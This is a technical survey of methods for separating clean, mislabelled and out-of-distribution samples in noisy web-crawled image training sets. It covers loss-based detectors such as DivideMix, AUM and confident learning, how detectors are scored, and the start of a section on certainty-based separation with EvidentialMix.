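# Separating clean, mislabelled and out-of-distribution training samples using prediction confidence and feature geometry

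## Three kinds of training sample and how a detector is scored

An image classifier learns from samples, each of which is an image with a label naming one class from a fixed list. Paying people to check every label is slow and expensive, so people often build training sets by typing a class name into a search engine and using it as the label for every image they download. Some of those labels are wrong. Research on label noise is about how to train a good classifier despite these errors, and much of it involves finding the bad samples using only the noisy training set.

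### Clean, mislabelled and out-of-distribution

*Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduces the problem with a dataset that has two classes, jasmine and cat. A search for "jasmine" mostly returns pictures of the plant, which are clean samples because the given label is the true class. A photograph of a cat that turns up under "jasmine" is a mislabelled sample, because its label is wrong but its true class is one of the dataset's classes. The search may also return a cartoon character called Jasmine, which is neither a plant nor a cat. That picture is an out-of-distribution (OOD) sample, and no label in the dataset can be right for it. Many papers call mislabelled samples closed-set or in-distribution (ID) noise and OOD samples open-set noise, as *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (2025) sets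 out.

Which kind a picture belongs to depends on the list of classes as much as on the picture. *EvidentialMix* (Sachdeva, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2020) shows the results of a search for "wolf", run to collect training pictures for a classifier that tells wolves from dogs. The dogs among the results are mislabelled, but they would be OOD if the task were to tell wolves from bears.

The distinction matters because relabelling fixes a mislabelled sample but not an OOD one. A cat labelled "jasmine" is still a useful picture of a cat, so relabelling it is better than discarding it. The cartoon character belongs to none of the classes, so any new label would also be wrong. The options for OOD samples are to remove them, soften their labels so that they favour no class, or use the images to learn general visual features.

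Mislabelled and OOD samples may also do different amounts of damage, but the evidence conflicts, and it is not safe to assume that OOD samples are generally harmless. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) reports 95.11% test accuracy for a network trained with 60% OOD noise and no mislabelled samples. Retraining without the OOD images lowered accuracy to 90.98%. *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (2021) likewise found that extra OOD images with random labels became harmless as their number grew, while extra mislabelled images continued to do harm. But when Wang and colleagues replaced 40% of CIFAR-10 with images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset, accuracy with ordinary training fell from 84.85% to 62.92%. It fell about as far, to 62.38%, when they instead gave 40% of the images wrong labels. They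 used a small network and no data augmentation (randomly cropped or flipped copies of the images), which may explain some of the difference from the other two papers' results.

Albert, Ortego and colleagues, in *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data* (2022), checked by hand how much of each kind appears in images from web searches. They drew three random subsets of 2,000 images from mini-WebVision, the first 50 classes of a dataset gathered from Google and Flickr. They first picked out the images whose label did not fit, then decided whether each of these belonged to another class on the list. On average, 70.3% of the images were clean, 5.3% were mislabelled and 24.4% were OOD, so about 82% of the noise was OOD.

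The number of OOD images ranged from 429 to 573 across the three subsets, but random draws of this size should differ by only a few dozen. The standard for calling an image OOD may have shifted between subsets. Still, OOD images made up at least 77% of the noise in every subset.

The mix of sample types depends on where the images come from. Clothing1M contains about a million pictures in 14 clothing classes, crawled from shopping sites such as Amazon, eBay and Taobao. About 40% of its labels are wrong, according to *Deep learning for computer vision constrained by limited supervision* (Albert, 2023). The 2022 paper by Albert and colleagues describes this noise as in-distribution to a very high degree, because the images were crawled only from clothing databases. A sweater labelled as a jacket, for example, still belongs to one of the 14 classes. Good results on Clothing1M are therefore evidence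 that a method can correct wrong labels, but hardly any evidence that it can handle OOD samples.

### Why detection is possible at all

OOD detectors used elsewhere in machine learning start from a classifier trained on clean data. A raw web crawl offers no such data, as *Embedding contrastive unsupervised features to cluster in- and out-of-distribution noise* (2022) points out. A detector for web-crawled data therefore has to rely on how a network behaves while it trains on the noisy set.

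A classification network first turns an image into a feature vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers computed in the layers before the output. Images that the network treats as similar get feature vectors that lie close together. The last layer turns this vector into one number per class, the logits z_1, …, z_K for K classes. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

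p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

The cross-entropy loss for a sample is −log p_y, where y is the given label. Training lowers the average of this loss.

Suppose there are three classes and the logits for an image are 4, 1 and 0. The softmax gives probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If the given label is the first class, the loss is 0.07. If it is the second class, the loss is 3.07. A high loss therefore means that the network assigns the given label a low probability. This would be a good sign of a wrong label if the network's predictions were right, but the network was trained on the same wrong labels.

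Wrong labels are easier to detect early in training, before the network memorises them. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) trained a small network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, after giving a fraction of the images random wrong labels. After five epochs (passes through the training set), the network predicted the true digit for 96.3% of the mislabelled images when 20% of the labels were wrong, and for 82.8% when 80% were wrong. It predicted the assigned wrong label for at most 3% of them. Memorisation, when the network also fits the wrong labels, began around epochs 10 to 12. By epoch 200, the network predicted the assigned wrong label for 96 to 98% of these images. With 40% of the labels wrong, test accuracy fell from a peak of 96.5% to 65.9% during training.

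The proportions of right and wrong labels make the order plausible. At 40% noise, 60% of the images of a 3 carry the label 3, and each of the nine wrong labels falls on only about 4.4% of them. Thousands of samples therefore push the network towards the rule "this shape is a 3", whereas it can fit a wrong label only by using peculiarities of the single image. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports a similar order in a language model trained on sums, some with wrong answers. The model at first gave the correct answer even to the sums whose training answer was wrong, and memorised the wrong answers later.

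Detection methods use this window by scoring the samples after a warm-up, a short stage of ordinary training, and before memorisation has gone far. The warm-up has no standard length. Wang and colleagues trained for two epochs before starting detection, while the 2022 method of Albert and colleagues waits until just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 50 of 100.

Networks do not always fit correct labels before wrong ones early in training. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes networks that fitted the wrong labels faster at the start, on both modular arithmetic and MNIST. The experiments used full-batch training, in which every update uses the whole training set. Image classifiers normally train on small batches, so the result is more a reason to be careful about the training recipe than a refutation of the usual pattern.

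The network cannot predict the true class first for an OOD sample, because that class is not one of its options. At best, it might stay unsure about the sample for a while. The MNIST experiment did not test this because it included no OOD samples.

### Test beds

Scoring a detector requires knowing which samples are bad. A web crawl does not include this information, so most researchers deliberately corrupt a clean dataset instead.

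The simplest method flips labels in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which each contain 60,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels. Symmetric flips choose the new label at random. Asymmetric flips choose a class that is plausibly confused with the original, such as truck to automobile or cat to dog. Both kinds of flip produce only mislabelled samples, whereas most of the bad samples in the mini-WebVision survey were OOD.

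The samples treated as clean also contain errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had crowd workers check suspicious labels in well-known test sets and confirmed errors in 0.54% of CIFAR-10 test images and 5.85% of CIFAR-100 test images. They did not check the training images, but if the error rate there is similar, a detector that correctly flags one of these natural errors will be scored as raising a false alarm. In 20 of the 585 CIFAR-100 images with confirmed errors, most workers saw both the given class and a suggested alternative, a case the three-way definition does not cover.

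To get OOD samples, experimenters replace some of the CIFAR images with outside pictures and keep the labels. The pictures usually come from ImageNet32, a low-resolution version of ImageNet, and Places365, a collection of scenes. Sachdeva and colleagues combine both kinds of noise using two parameters. ρ is the share of bad samples in the training set, and ω is the share of those that are mislabelled. With ρ = 0.6 and ω = 0.25, the set holds 15% mislabelled samples, 45% OOD samples and 40% clean ones. Only this sort of test bed allows a three-way separation to be scored directly, because the experimenter knows the kind of every sample.

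The weakness of injecting OOD images is that their labels are arbitrary, so a lighthouse may be labelled "frog". When a search engine returns a wrong image, it is usually because the surrounding text matched the query, and the image often has something in common with the class. In *An accurate detection is not all you need to combat label noise*, Albert, Valmadre and colleagues (2024) give this difference as the reason they could separate injected images from the rest more cleanly than real web noise. The datasets that supply the injected images can also overlap with the dataset that receives them. Wang and colleagues suspect that some of their ImageNet32 and CIFAR-100 images were so close to CIFAR-10 classes that they behaved as mislabelled samples.

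CNWL (Controlled Noisy Web Labels) was an attempt to combine realistic noise with known labels. For *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) collected 212,588 images through Google image search for the classes of two existing datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 everyday classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). Three to five workers judged whether each image matched its class, and the majority decided. The researchers then replaced part of the original training set with the images judged wrong, at ten levels from 0 to 80%.

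For the question of three kinds of sample, CNWL has an awkward gap. The workers answered only whether the label was correct, so the benchmark does not record whether a wrong image is mislabelled or OOD. The noise level is also the same in every class, whereas in WebVision some classes are far dirtier than others. And the clean images come from a curated dataset while the bad ones come from the web, which could in principle help a detector for the wrong reason. (When Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the sets from web images alone, their results held up, but those results concerned training and not detection.)

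They also used CNWL to question the early-learning account. Under flipped labels, accuracy on clean validation images peaks and then drops a long way as the network memorises the noise. Under web noise the drop was much smaller, and on Stanford Cars it almost vanished. They concluded that networks may not learn general patterns first when the noise comes from the web. This evidence is indirect, because validation accuracy doesn't show when the network fitted each training sample. The smaller drop could also mean that memorising web noise does less harm. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the MNIST percentages apply to a web crawl.

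Datasets collected from the web, such as WebVision and Clothing1M, contain real noise, but nobody knows which samples are bad, so experimenters can measure only the accuracy of the final classifier.

### Scoring a detector

A typical detector gives more suspicious samples higher scores and flags those whose scores reach a threshold. Noise recall is the share of bad samples it flags. Clean recall is the share of clean samples it does not flag. Both depend on the threshold, and flagging every sample gives a noise recall of 100%.

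AUROC avoids this by measuring how well the scores rank the samples. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad sample has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. For a detector that outputs only yes or no, AUROC equals the average of the two recalls. The 2024 paper by Albert and colleagues seems to report this kind of AUROC. On CNWL with 20% noise, its detector has a clean recall of 89.3%, a noise recall of 80.5% and an AUROC of 84.9%. An AUROC of this kind describes a single threshold, so it should not be compared with one computed from a full ranking.

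*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) has each detector flag as many samples as there are bad labels. If 30% of the labels are bad, every detector flags the 30% of samples with the highest scores, and its false negative rate is the share of bad samples it missed. A perfect detector scores 0% and a random one scores 70%. The comparison is fair and easy to read, but it requires knowing the noise rate, which for a web crawl means first checking a sample of labels by hand.

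All of these measures divide samples into only two kinds, good and bad, which can hide differences between detectors. For example, suppose two invented detectors, A and B, each flag 300 samples from a set of 1,000 with roughly the same mix of sample types as mini-WebVision.

| | In the dataset | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 700 | 30 | 30 |
| Mislabelled | 50 | 45 | 20 |
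| OOD | 250 | 225 | 250 |

Both detectors catch 270 of the 300 bad samples. At this budget, each has a noise recall of 90%, a false negative rate of 10% and a clean recall of 95.7% (670/700). But B misses 30 of the 50 mislabelled samples, which are the only bad samples that relabelling could fix.

Detector A is more balanced, but its flags do not distinguish mislabelled samples from out-of-distribution ones. If we relabel everything it flags, 225 of the 300 new labels will be wrong. If we discard everything it flags, we lose 45 mislabelled samples that could be corrected and 30 clean ones. Pickler and colleagues assume that an expert gives every flagged sample its correct label. That is a reasonable simplification for mislabelled samples, but it cannot hold for the 225 out-of-distribution samples, which have no correct label.

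Three-way accuracy does not help much either. If we treat all of A's flagged samples as OOD, we classify 670 + 225 = 895 of the 1,000 samples correctly. Accuracy is then 89.5%, even though we have not identified any mislabelled samples.

AUROC can also hide poor performance on one kind of bad sample, because the overall value is an average of the values for the two kinds, weighted by their numbers. With 50 mislabelled and 250 OOD samples, a score that reaches an AUROC of 0.96 on the OOD samples but only 0.60 on the mislabelled ones has an overall AUROC of (50 × 0.60 + 250 × 0.96)/300 = 0.90.

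A common fix is to score each kind against everything else. The 2022 paper by Albert and colleagues does this for the training loss, on CIFAR-100 with 20% mislabelled and 20% OOD samples. The loss gets an AUROC of 95% for picking out clean samples, 87% for mislabelled ones and 81% for OOD ones. The 87% and 81% are no evidence that the loss can separate mislabelled from OOD samples, because a score that cannot distinguish them at all can get 87.5% for both. Suppose a score ranks every bad sample above every clean one and orders the bad ones at random. A mislabelled sample then ranks above all the clean samples (60% of the dataset) and, on average, half of the OOD ones (20% of the dataset), which gives (60 × 1 + 20 × 0.5)/80 = 87.5%. The calculation is the same for OOD samples. *Data-driven Meta-set Based Fine-Grained Visual Classification* (2020) found, in a small check with ten web images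 of each kind, that mislabelled and OOD images had similar losses, both well above those of clean images. The AUROC between mislabelled and OOD samples, with the clean ones left out, is more informative, because a score that cannot tell them apart gets 50%.

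## Disagreement between the prediction and the given label

The training loss is a score for finding wrong labels that needs no extra computation, because every training run already computes it. The small-loss rule treats samples with a low loss as clean. Applying it requires choosing a cut-off, a measure of disagreement and when in training to measure it. Most of the methods in this section differ only in those choices.

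### The small-loss rule in DivideMix

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) uses a much-copied version of the rule. It first warms up the network on all samples with their given labels, for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, 30 on CIFAR-100 and one each on Clothing1M and WebVision. It then computes the loss of every training sample. If the warm-up has worked, a histogram of these losses has two peaks, one near zero, where most clean samples lie, and one at higher values.

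The next step fits a mixture model of two normal curves to the losses. The fitting algorithm, expectation-maximisation, alternates between working out how likely each sample is to belong to each curve and re-estimating the curves from those probabilities. If the low-loss curve has density N_1 and holds a share a_1 of the samples, and the high-loss curve has N_2 and a_2, the probability that a sample with loss ℓ is clean is

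w = a_1 N_1(ℓ) / (a_1 N_1(ℓ) + a_2 N_2(ℓ))

Suppose the losses run from 0 to 1 after rescaling. The low curve has mean 0.1, standard deviation 0.1 and 60% of the samples, and the high curve has mean 0.6, standard deviation 0.2 and the other 40%. A sample with a loss of 0.30 then has w = 0.56, and one with a loss of 0.35 has w = 0.22. Li and colleagues usually treat a sample as clean if w is at least 0.5, so only the first would count as clean. The fit only identifies two humps in the losses, and it is an interpretation that the lower one holds the clean samples and the upper one the bad ones.

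A network that selects its own training data can reinforce its mistakes. If a mislabelled sample enters the clean set, the network trains on the wrong label, which lowers the sample's loss further and makes it look cleaner at the next epoch. Li and colleagues therefore train two networks, and each one divides the data for the other. They discard the labels of samples below the cut-off and replace them with labels based on both networks' predictions.

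DivideMix had 94.4% test accuracy at the end of training on CIFAR-10 with half the labels flipped at random, against 57.9% for ordinary training. The exchange between networks accounts for little of this improvement. One network of the pair, tested alone, reached 93.7%, and a single network that divided its own data reached 93.3%. The gap between these two was somewhat larger on CIFAR-100 with 80% noise, at 57.6% against 56.3%.

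The mixture fit can fail when the wrong labels follow a pattern. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, the network fitted many wrong labels during the warm-up and became overconfident. Most losses were then near zero, so their distribution had no second peak for the mixture model to fit. Li and colleagues add a penalty for confident predictions during the warm-up, which spreads the losses out again.

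### Three measures of disagreement

Pickler and colleagues compare cross-entropy with two other measures of how much a prediction disagrees with a label. All three need only the logits. As before, y is the given label, z_k are the logits and p_k the probabilities.

- Cross-entropy: CE = −log p_y.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence: JSD = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(e‖m). Here e is the label written as a distribution, with 1 for class y and 0 elsewhere, m is the average of p and e, and D(a‖b) is the sum over classes of a_k log(a_k/b_k).
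- Logit margin: LM = (largest logit among the other classes) − z_y. It is negative if the network's top class is the given label and positive if some other class scores higher.

The table shows the scores for the previous section's image, which has logits 4, 1 and 0, under each of its three possible labels. The JSD uses base-2 logarithms, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

| Given label | p_y | CE | JSD | LM |
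|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 0.936 | 0.07 | 0.03 | −3 |
| Second class | 0.047 | 3.07 | 0.86 | 3 |
| Third class | 0.017 | 4.07 | 0.94 | 4 |

Cross-entropy and the JSD always put samples in the same order. Because e has all its weight on one class, the other classes' probabilities drop out of the formula, which reduces to

JSD = 1 + ½ [p_y log₂ p_y − (1 + p_y) log₂(1 + p_y)]

The derivative with respect to p_y is ½ log₂(p_y / (1 + p_y)), which is always negative. Both scores therefore depend only on p_y and fall as it rises, so a detector that flags the worst 20% of samples will flag the same ones with either score.

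A mixture model can still classify a sample differently under cross-entropy and JSD, because it uses the distances between scores and not just their order. When p_y drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, cross-entropy doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while JSD rises only from 0.96 to just under 1. Suppose the clean samples cluster around p_y = 0.9 and the bad ones around 0.01, and that the two fitted curves have equal widths and sizes, so the boundary lies halfway between their means. The boundary is then at a cross-entropy of 2.36, where p_y = 0.09, or at a JSD of 0.51, where p_y = 0.29. The model would therefore classify a sample with p_y = 0.2 as clean using cross-entropy but as bad using JSD.

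The logit margin can rank samples differently from cross-entropy. It is the strongest rival class's logit minus the given label's logit, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose one sample has p_y = 0.3 and a rival class at 0.6, while another has p_y = 0.2 and eight other classes at 0.1 each. Cross-entropy is higher for the second sample (1.61 against 1.20), but the margin is higher for the first (0.69 against −0.69) because the second sample's given label is still the network's top prediction.

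### Averaging over epochs

A single epoch gives a noisy score. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, plotted the margins of one clean and one mislabelled CIFAR-10 image during training, and the two lines crossed several times. The running averages separated after the first few epochs and stayed apart. Their score, the area under the margin (AUM), is this average:

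AUM = (1/T) × sum over epochs t = 1, …, T of (z_y − largest other logit)

AUM has the opposite sign to LM above, so a low AUM is suspicious. An image of a bird labelled "dog" gets a low AUM because the network scores "bird" above "dog" for most of training.

Zero would be a poor cut-off because up to 40% of the clean samples in CIFAR-100 had a negative AUM when 40% of the labels were wrong. Pleiss and colleagues find a cut-off by adding a fake class to the network and moving a few randomly chosen images into it. The network can learn those labels only by memorising them, so these threshold samples should behave like mislabelled ones. Pleiss and colleagues flag every sample whose AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile of the threshold samples' AUMs. They stop training at the first cut in the learning rate, before the network has memorised much, and then repeat the procedure with different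 threshold samples so that every image is assessed.

On the first 50 classes of WebVision, the detector flagged 17.8% of the images, and removing them cut the classifier's error from 21.4% to 19.8%. In a hand check, Albert and colleagues found that nearly 30% of the images in those classes were bad. Even if every flagged image was bad, the detector would have caught only about 60% of the bad images, assuming it and the hand check used the same standard.

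Threshold samples set a poor cut-off when the mislabelled images of a class all get the same wrong label. Suppose 40% of all bird images carry the label "dog". The network then learns to predict roughly 60% bird and 40% dog for every bird, so a mislabelled bird has a margin of log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4. A bird moved to the fake class has a margin of about −1.8, because with ten real classes the network gives the fake one a probability of only about 1/11. The cut-off is therefore far below the margins of the mislabelled birds, and the method doesn't flag them. On CIFAR-10 with this kind of noise, removing the flagged samples lowered test error from 23.7% to 10.3% when 20% of the labels were wrong, but only from 43.7% to 41.3% when 40% were wrong.

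*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) averages the probability of the given label across epochs, instead of the margin, and also records its standard deviation. Its experiments use text and the language model RoBERTa. Samples with a high average and little variation are easy to learn, samples with large variation are ambiguous, and samples with a low average and little variation are hard to learn. The hard group often contains label errors, but it also contains correctly labelled samples. On WinoGrande, a set of pronoun puzzles with rigorously checked labels, training on only the hardest third gave 77.9% validation accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a random third. This gain suggests that most labels in the hardest third were correct.

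The result also depends on whether one averages the probabilities before computing the score or averages the scores from each epoch. Two invented samples have the following values of p_y over four epochs.

| p_y by epoch | Average CE | Average JSD | CE of the average p_y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.001 | 1.81 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.49 | 1.20 |

The first sample has the worse average cross-entropy because of one epoch with a high loss, while the second is worse on the other two scores. Cross-entropy and the JSD rank samples in the same order for a single prediction or for averaged probabilities, but their orders can differ when the scores themselves are averaged.

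### Confident learning

The same probability can be stronger evidence for one class than for another. If a network is generally less confident when it predicts "fox" than when it predicts "dog", 0.6 may be strong evidence for "fox" and weak evidence for "dog". Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, correct for this with a separate threshold for each class. They split the data into four parts and train four networks, each leaving out a different part, to get held-out predictions, which come from a network that has not trained on the sample.

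The threshold t_j for class j is the average predicted probability of j among the samples labelled j. A sample counts as a probable member of class j if its predicted probability of j is at least t_j. If several classes meet their thresholds, the sample is assigned to the one with the highest probability. The matrix entry C[i][j] is the number of samples labelled i that probably belong to j. Samples counted off the diagonal are suspected label errors.

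Suppose the thresholds are 0.6 for fox and 0.8 for dog. If the network predicts dog at 0.85 for a picture labelled "fox", the picture goes into cell C[fox][dog] and is flagged. If it predicts dog at 0.70 and fox at 0.20, neither class reaches its threshold and the picture goes into no cell, even though "dog" is the top prediction.

The matrix also gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Suppose 1,000 pictures are labelled "fox", of which 600 are counted as foxes, 150 as dogs and 50 as wolves, while 200 are not counted in any class. Scaling the row up to 1,000 gives 750 foxes, 187.5 dogs and 62.5 wolves, so an estimated 250 labels are wrong. One variant of the method, prune by class, removes the 250 pictures with the lowest probability of "fox", whichever cell they were in. Another, prune by noise rate, works cell by cell and removes the pictures for which the probability of the suspected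 class exceeds that of the given class by the most.

On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, spread over all pairs of classes, flagging the off-diagonal samples found 86% of the errors, but a third of the flagged samples were clean. On the ImageNet training set, Northcutt and colleagues checked 500 flagged images by hand and judged that 58% had a real problem, though not always a wrong label. The largest off-diagonal count was 645 images labelled "projectile" that looked like "missile", which is a type of projectile. Other images showed several objects or belonged to a class that appeared in the dataset twice.

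An OOD sample whose predicted probabilities are nearly equal across classes reaches no threshold and enters no cell. Northcutt and colleagues count this as an advantage, because it keeps images from an "alien class" from distorting the estimates. But a detector that flags only off-diagonal samples will leave such an image in the training set with its wrong label.

### Which combination works best

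The benchmark by Pickler and colleagues tests the components of these methods separately. It describes a detector by three choices: whether the predictions come from a network that trained on the sample or are held out, which measure of disagreement it uses, and how it combines results across epochs. AUM, for example, uses a network that trained on the sample, measures disagreement by the logit margin, and averages the scores across epochs. Eight of the combinations they tested were new.

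The detectors were tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with artificial noise, on three image sets with real noise and on seven tabular data sets, for 17 settings in all. The artificial noise was either symmetric or pairflip, in which all the errors from one class go to a single other class. The real noise came from CIFAR-10N (CIFAR-10 relabelled by crowd workers), Clothing1M and Food-101N, a set of food pictures in 101 classes. The table gives the false negative rate in per cent when each detector flags as many samples as there are bad labels. "MeanProb" marks detectors that average the probabilities over all epochs before computing the score.

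| Detector | CIFAR-10 pairflip 20% | CIFAR-10 symmetric 20% | CIFAR-100 pairflip 20% | CIFAR-10N 40% | Clothing1M 38% | Food-101N 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE, last epoch | 13.3 | 9.0 | 49.3 | 15.8 | 32.3 | 43.8 |
| CE, average of scores | 15.6 | 7.5 | 47.1 | 17.2 | 32.1 | 36.2 |
| LM, average of scores (AUM) | 8.3 | 7.1 | 22.2 | 13.1 | 29.1 | 37.7 |
| AUM with held-out predictions | 18.7 | 7.9 | 35.5 | 14.9 | 29.4 | 39.2 |
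| CE, MeanProb (cartography) | 8.1 | 7.6 | 41.4 | 15.4 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| LM, MeanProb | 6.1 | 7.2 | 17.7 | 12.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| Confident learning, count matrix, held-out | 23.1 | 23.8 | 44.6 | 27.8 | 41.6 | 66.3 |

The choice of measure hardly matters under symmetric noise, but it matters a great deal under pairflip noise, where a mislabelled sample has one strong rival class that the margin can detect. On CIFAR-100, averaged cross-entropy missed nearly half the label errors, while the margin on mean probabilities missed 17.7%. The margin also did better on CIFAR-10N and Clothing1M, which suggests that people also tend to confuse a class with a few particular others.

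Pickler and colleagues recommend the logit margin on mean probabilities as the most reliable choice for someone who does not know what kind of noise to expect. For images the table bears this out, although it is not the best in every column. Their description of it as near-optimal in all 17 settings goes too far. On Cardiotocography, a small medical table, it missed 30.6% of the errors, against 20.9% for the best detector, which clusters samples by how their scores develop during training. (That detector had some help, since they gave it the true noise rate.)

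Food-101N is the exception among the image sets, and Pickler and colleagues do not know why. The reason may be that some of its pictures fit none of the 101 classes, so no single alternative to the given label stands out. The dataset records only whether each label is right, so it cannot be used to test this explanation.

Held-out predictions usually made detection worse in the benchmark, although they should help because a network cannot memorise labels it never sees. Using them for AUM raised the false negative rate in every column of the table, most of all under pairflip noise. Confident learning gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, held-out predictions cut the false negative rate of prune by class from 18.3% to 9.3% under 20% symmetric noise, but raised it from 21.1% to 33.1% under pairflip noise. Pickler and colleagues suggest that each network is weaker because it trains on less data, and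 that scores from different networks may not be comparable. Held-out predictions did improve last-epoch scores on three tabular sets where the network had memorised many wrong labels, but averaging scores over epochs without held-out predictions generally helped more.

Confident learning determines how many samples to flag, so the comparison may seem unfair to it. When Pickler and colleagues used that number for both methods, the margin on mean probabilities still missed fewer errors on every image set, though the difference on Clothing1M was only two percentage points.

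Automatic cleaning is unreliable on real label noise. On Clothing1M, the best detector in the table missed 28% of the wrong labels. Because it flagged as many samples as there were wrong labels, 28% of the samples it flagged were clean. All these methods rely on correct labels outnumbering each kind of wrong label. In one Clothing1M class, 149 labels were correct and 1,185 were wrong, and most detectors did no better than chance.

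The benchmark creates artificial noise only by flipping labels, so its artificial-noise settings contain no deliberately added OOD samples. It also leaves out detectors that use neighbours in feature space, so it does not show whether they outperform the loss on web noise.

### Clean samples that are hard to learn

The main weakness of the small-loss rule is that a correctly labelled sample can also have a high loss. A dog of a rare breed, photographed from an odd angle, looks unlike most other dogs in the training set, so the network is slow to learn to classify it correctly. A strict loss cut-off discards such pictures, but loosening it lets in mislabelled samples. Losing the hard samples hurts training because they often contain information that the easy ones lack.

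Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, try to recover these samples by looking at which way the predictions move during training. They trained a network on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N and selected samples with an average loss above 1.2 over the first 30 epochs. These included correctly labelled dogs that were hard to learn and cats mislabelled "dog". For the dogs, the probability of "dog" was low but rose faster than that of any other class. For the cats, the probability of "cat" rose slightly faster than that of "dog".

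One method tracks the gap in confidence between the given label y and each other class c, d_c(t) = p_y(t) − p_c(t), where t is the epoch. It then applies the Mann-Kendall test, which compares every pair of epochs and checks whether the gap is larger in the later one. The test statistic S is the number of rising pairs minus the number of falling pairs. If there is no trend over n epochs, S has mean zero and variance n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18. After 30 epochs, the gap must rise in at least 284 of the 435 pairs, or about 65%, to be significant at the 1% level. A sample passes only if its gap to every other class meets this threshold.

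Confidence tracking can supplement an existing detector. A sample then goes into the clean set if either the detector or the trend test accepts it. On CIFAR-100, averaged over four kinds of noise, adding the test to a mixture model like the one in DivideMix raised clean recall from 69.3% to 82.4%. Adding it to a version of AUM raised recall only from 84.1% to 85.6%, perhaps because AUM already used many epochs and had lost fewer clean samples. Pan and colleagues report that precision held up in both cases.

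The gains in the final classifier's accuracy were smaller. Over eight settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, average test accuracy rose from 76.9% to 78.5% with the mixture model and from 76.9% to 77.6% with AUM. The mixture model's largest gain, from 65.3% to 68.8%, came on CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, where losses are least informative. Adding the test to the full DivideMix method raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on Food-101N and 0.06 on Clothing1M. The test seems most useful for a detector that throws out many clean samples, and much less useful for a strong training method that can still learn from the images it rejects.

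The trend test still depends on early learning, because the probabilities of the wrong labels rise fastest once memorisation dominates. Pan and colleagues find that removing suspected samples during training delays memorisation for most of the run.

### A high loss does not show whether any label fits

All these scores measure how much a prediction disagrees with the given label, but not whether another label in the dataset would be right. Suppose two images both have p_y = 0.05. For the first, the network gives 0.93 to another class, which may well be the true one. For the second, it gives 0.05 to each of 20 classes. Both images have a cross-entropy of 3.0 and the same JSD, so no cut-off on either score can separate them. Jo-SRC, a method that uses the JSD to choose clean samples, therefore needs a further test to find the OOD samples among the rest.

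The logit margin does distinguish the two images (2.9 for the first and 0 for the second), but it makes the image that may fit no class look less suspicious than the one that relabelling could fix. The trend test could fail in a similar way. It rejects a mislabelled cat because "cat" rises faster than the given label, but an OOD image has no true class in the dataset that could do the same. If the network slowly learns the given label, every gap may rise and the image will pass as a hard clean sample. Pan and colleagues' experiments with artificial noise only flip labels, so they do not test this.

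Sachdeva and colleagues describe DivideMix as a method for closed-set noise. It divides the data into clean and noisy samples, then guesses a new label for every noisy sample from the existing classes. On mini-WebVision, where most of the noisy images are out-of-distribution, many of those new labels are likely to be wrong too.

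## Telling mislabelled from out-of-distribution samples by how certain the prediction is

A high loss doesn't show whether another label would fit the image, but the way the network spreads probability over the other classes may. Albert and colleagues (2022) describe an ideal case in which a network has learned the classes from a web crawl without memorising any wrong labels. It confidently predicts the given label for a clean sample and a different class for a mislabelled one. Its prediction for an OOD sample is uncertain because no class fits.

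Separating all three kinds therefore takes a measure of certainty as well as one of agreement. Agreement is the probability of the given label, p_y. A convenient measure of certainty is the sum of the squared probabilities,

C = p_1² + … + p_K²

The certainty C equals 1 if a single class gets all the probability and 1/K if all K classes get the same share. The two images at the end of the previous section had the same loss, but C is 0.87 for the one with a probability of 0.93 on a class other than its label and only 0.05 for the one with a flat prediction. Certainty alone can't separate clean from mislabelled samples, because both get certain predictions.

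### EvidentialMix puts uncertain predictions in the middle

Sachdeva and colleagues combine agreement and certainty in a single loss, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) had proposed in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* to train networks that also estimate their uncertainty. An evidential network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible list of class probabilities is, whereas an ordinary classifier outputs only one such list. The distribution starts broad when there is little evidence and concentrates around one list as evidence increases.

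In EvidentialMix, the evidence for a class is its logit, or zero if the logit is negative. Adding 1 to the evidence for class k gives α_k, and S is the sum of all the α_k. The expected probability of class k is then p_k = α_k/S, and the loss is

ℓ = sum over classes k of [(y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k)/(S + 1)]

where y_k is 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. The first term is the squared error of the prediction. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, which shrinks as the evidence grows.

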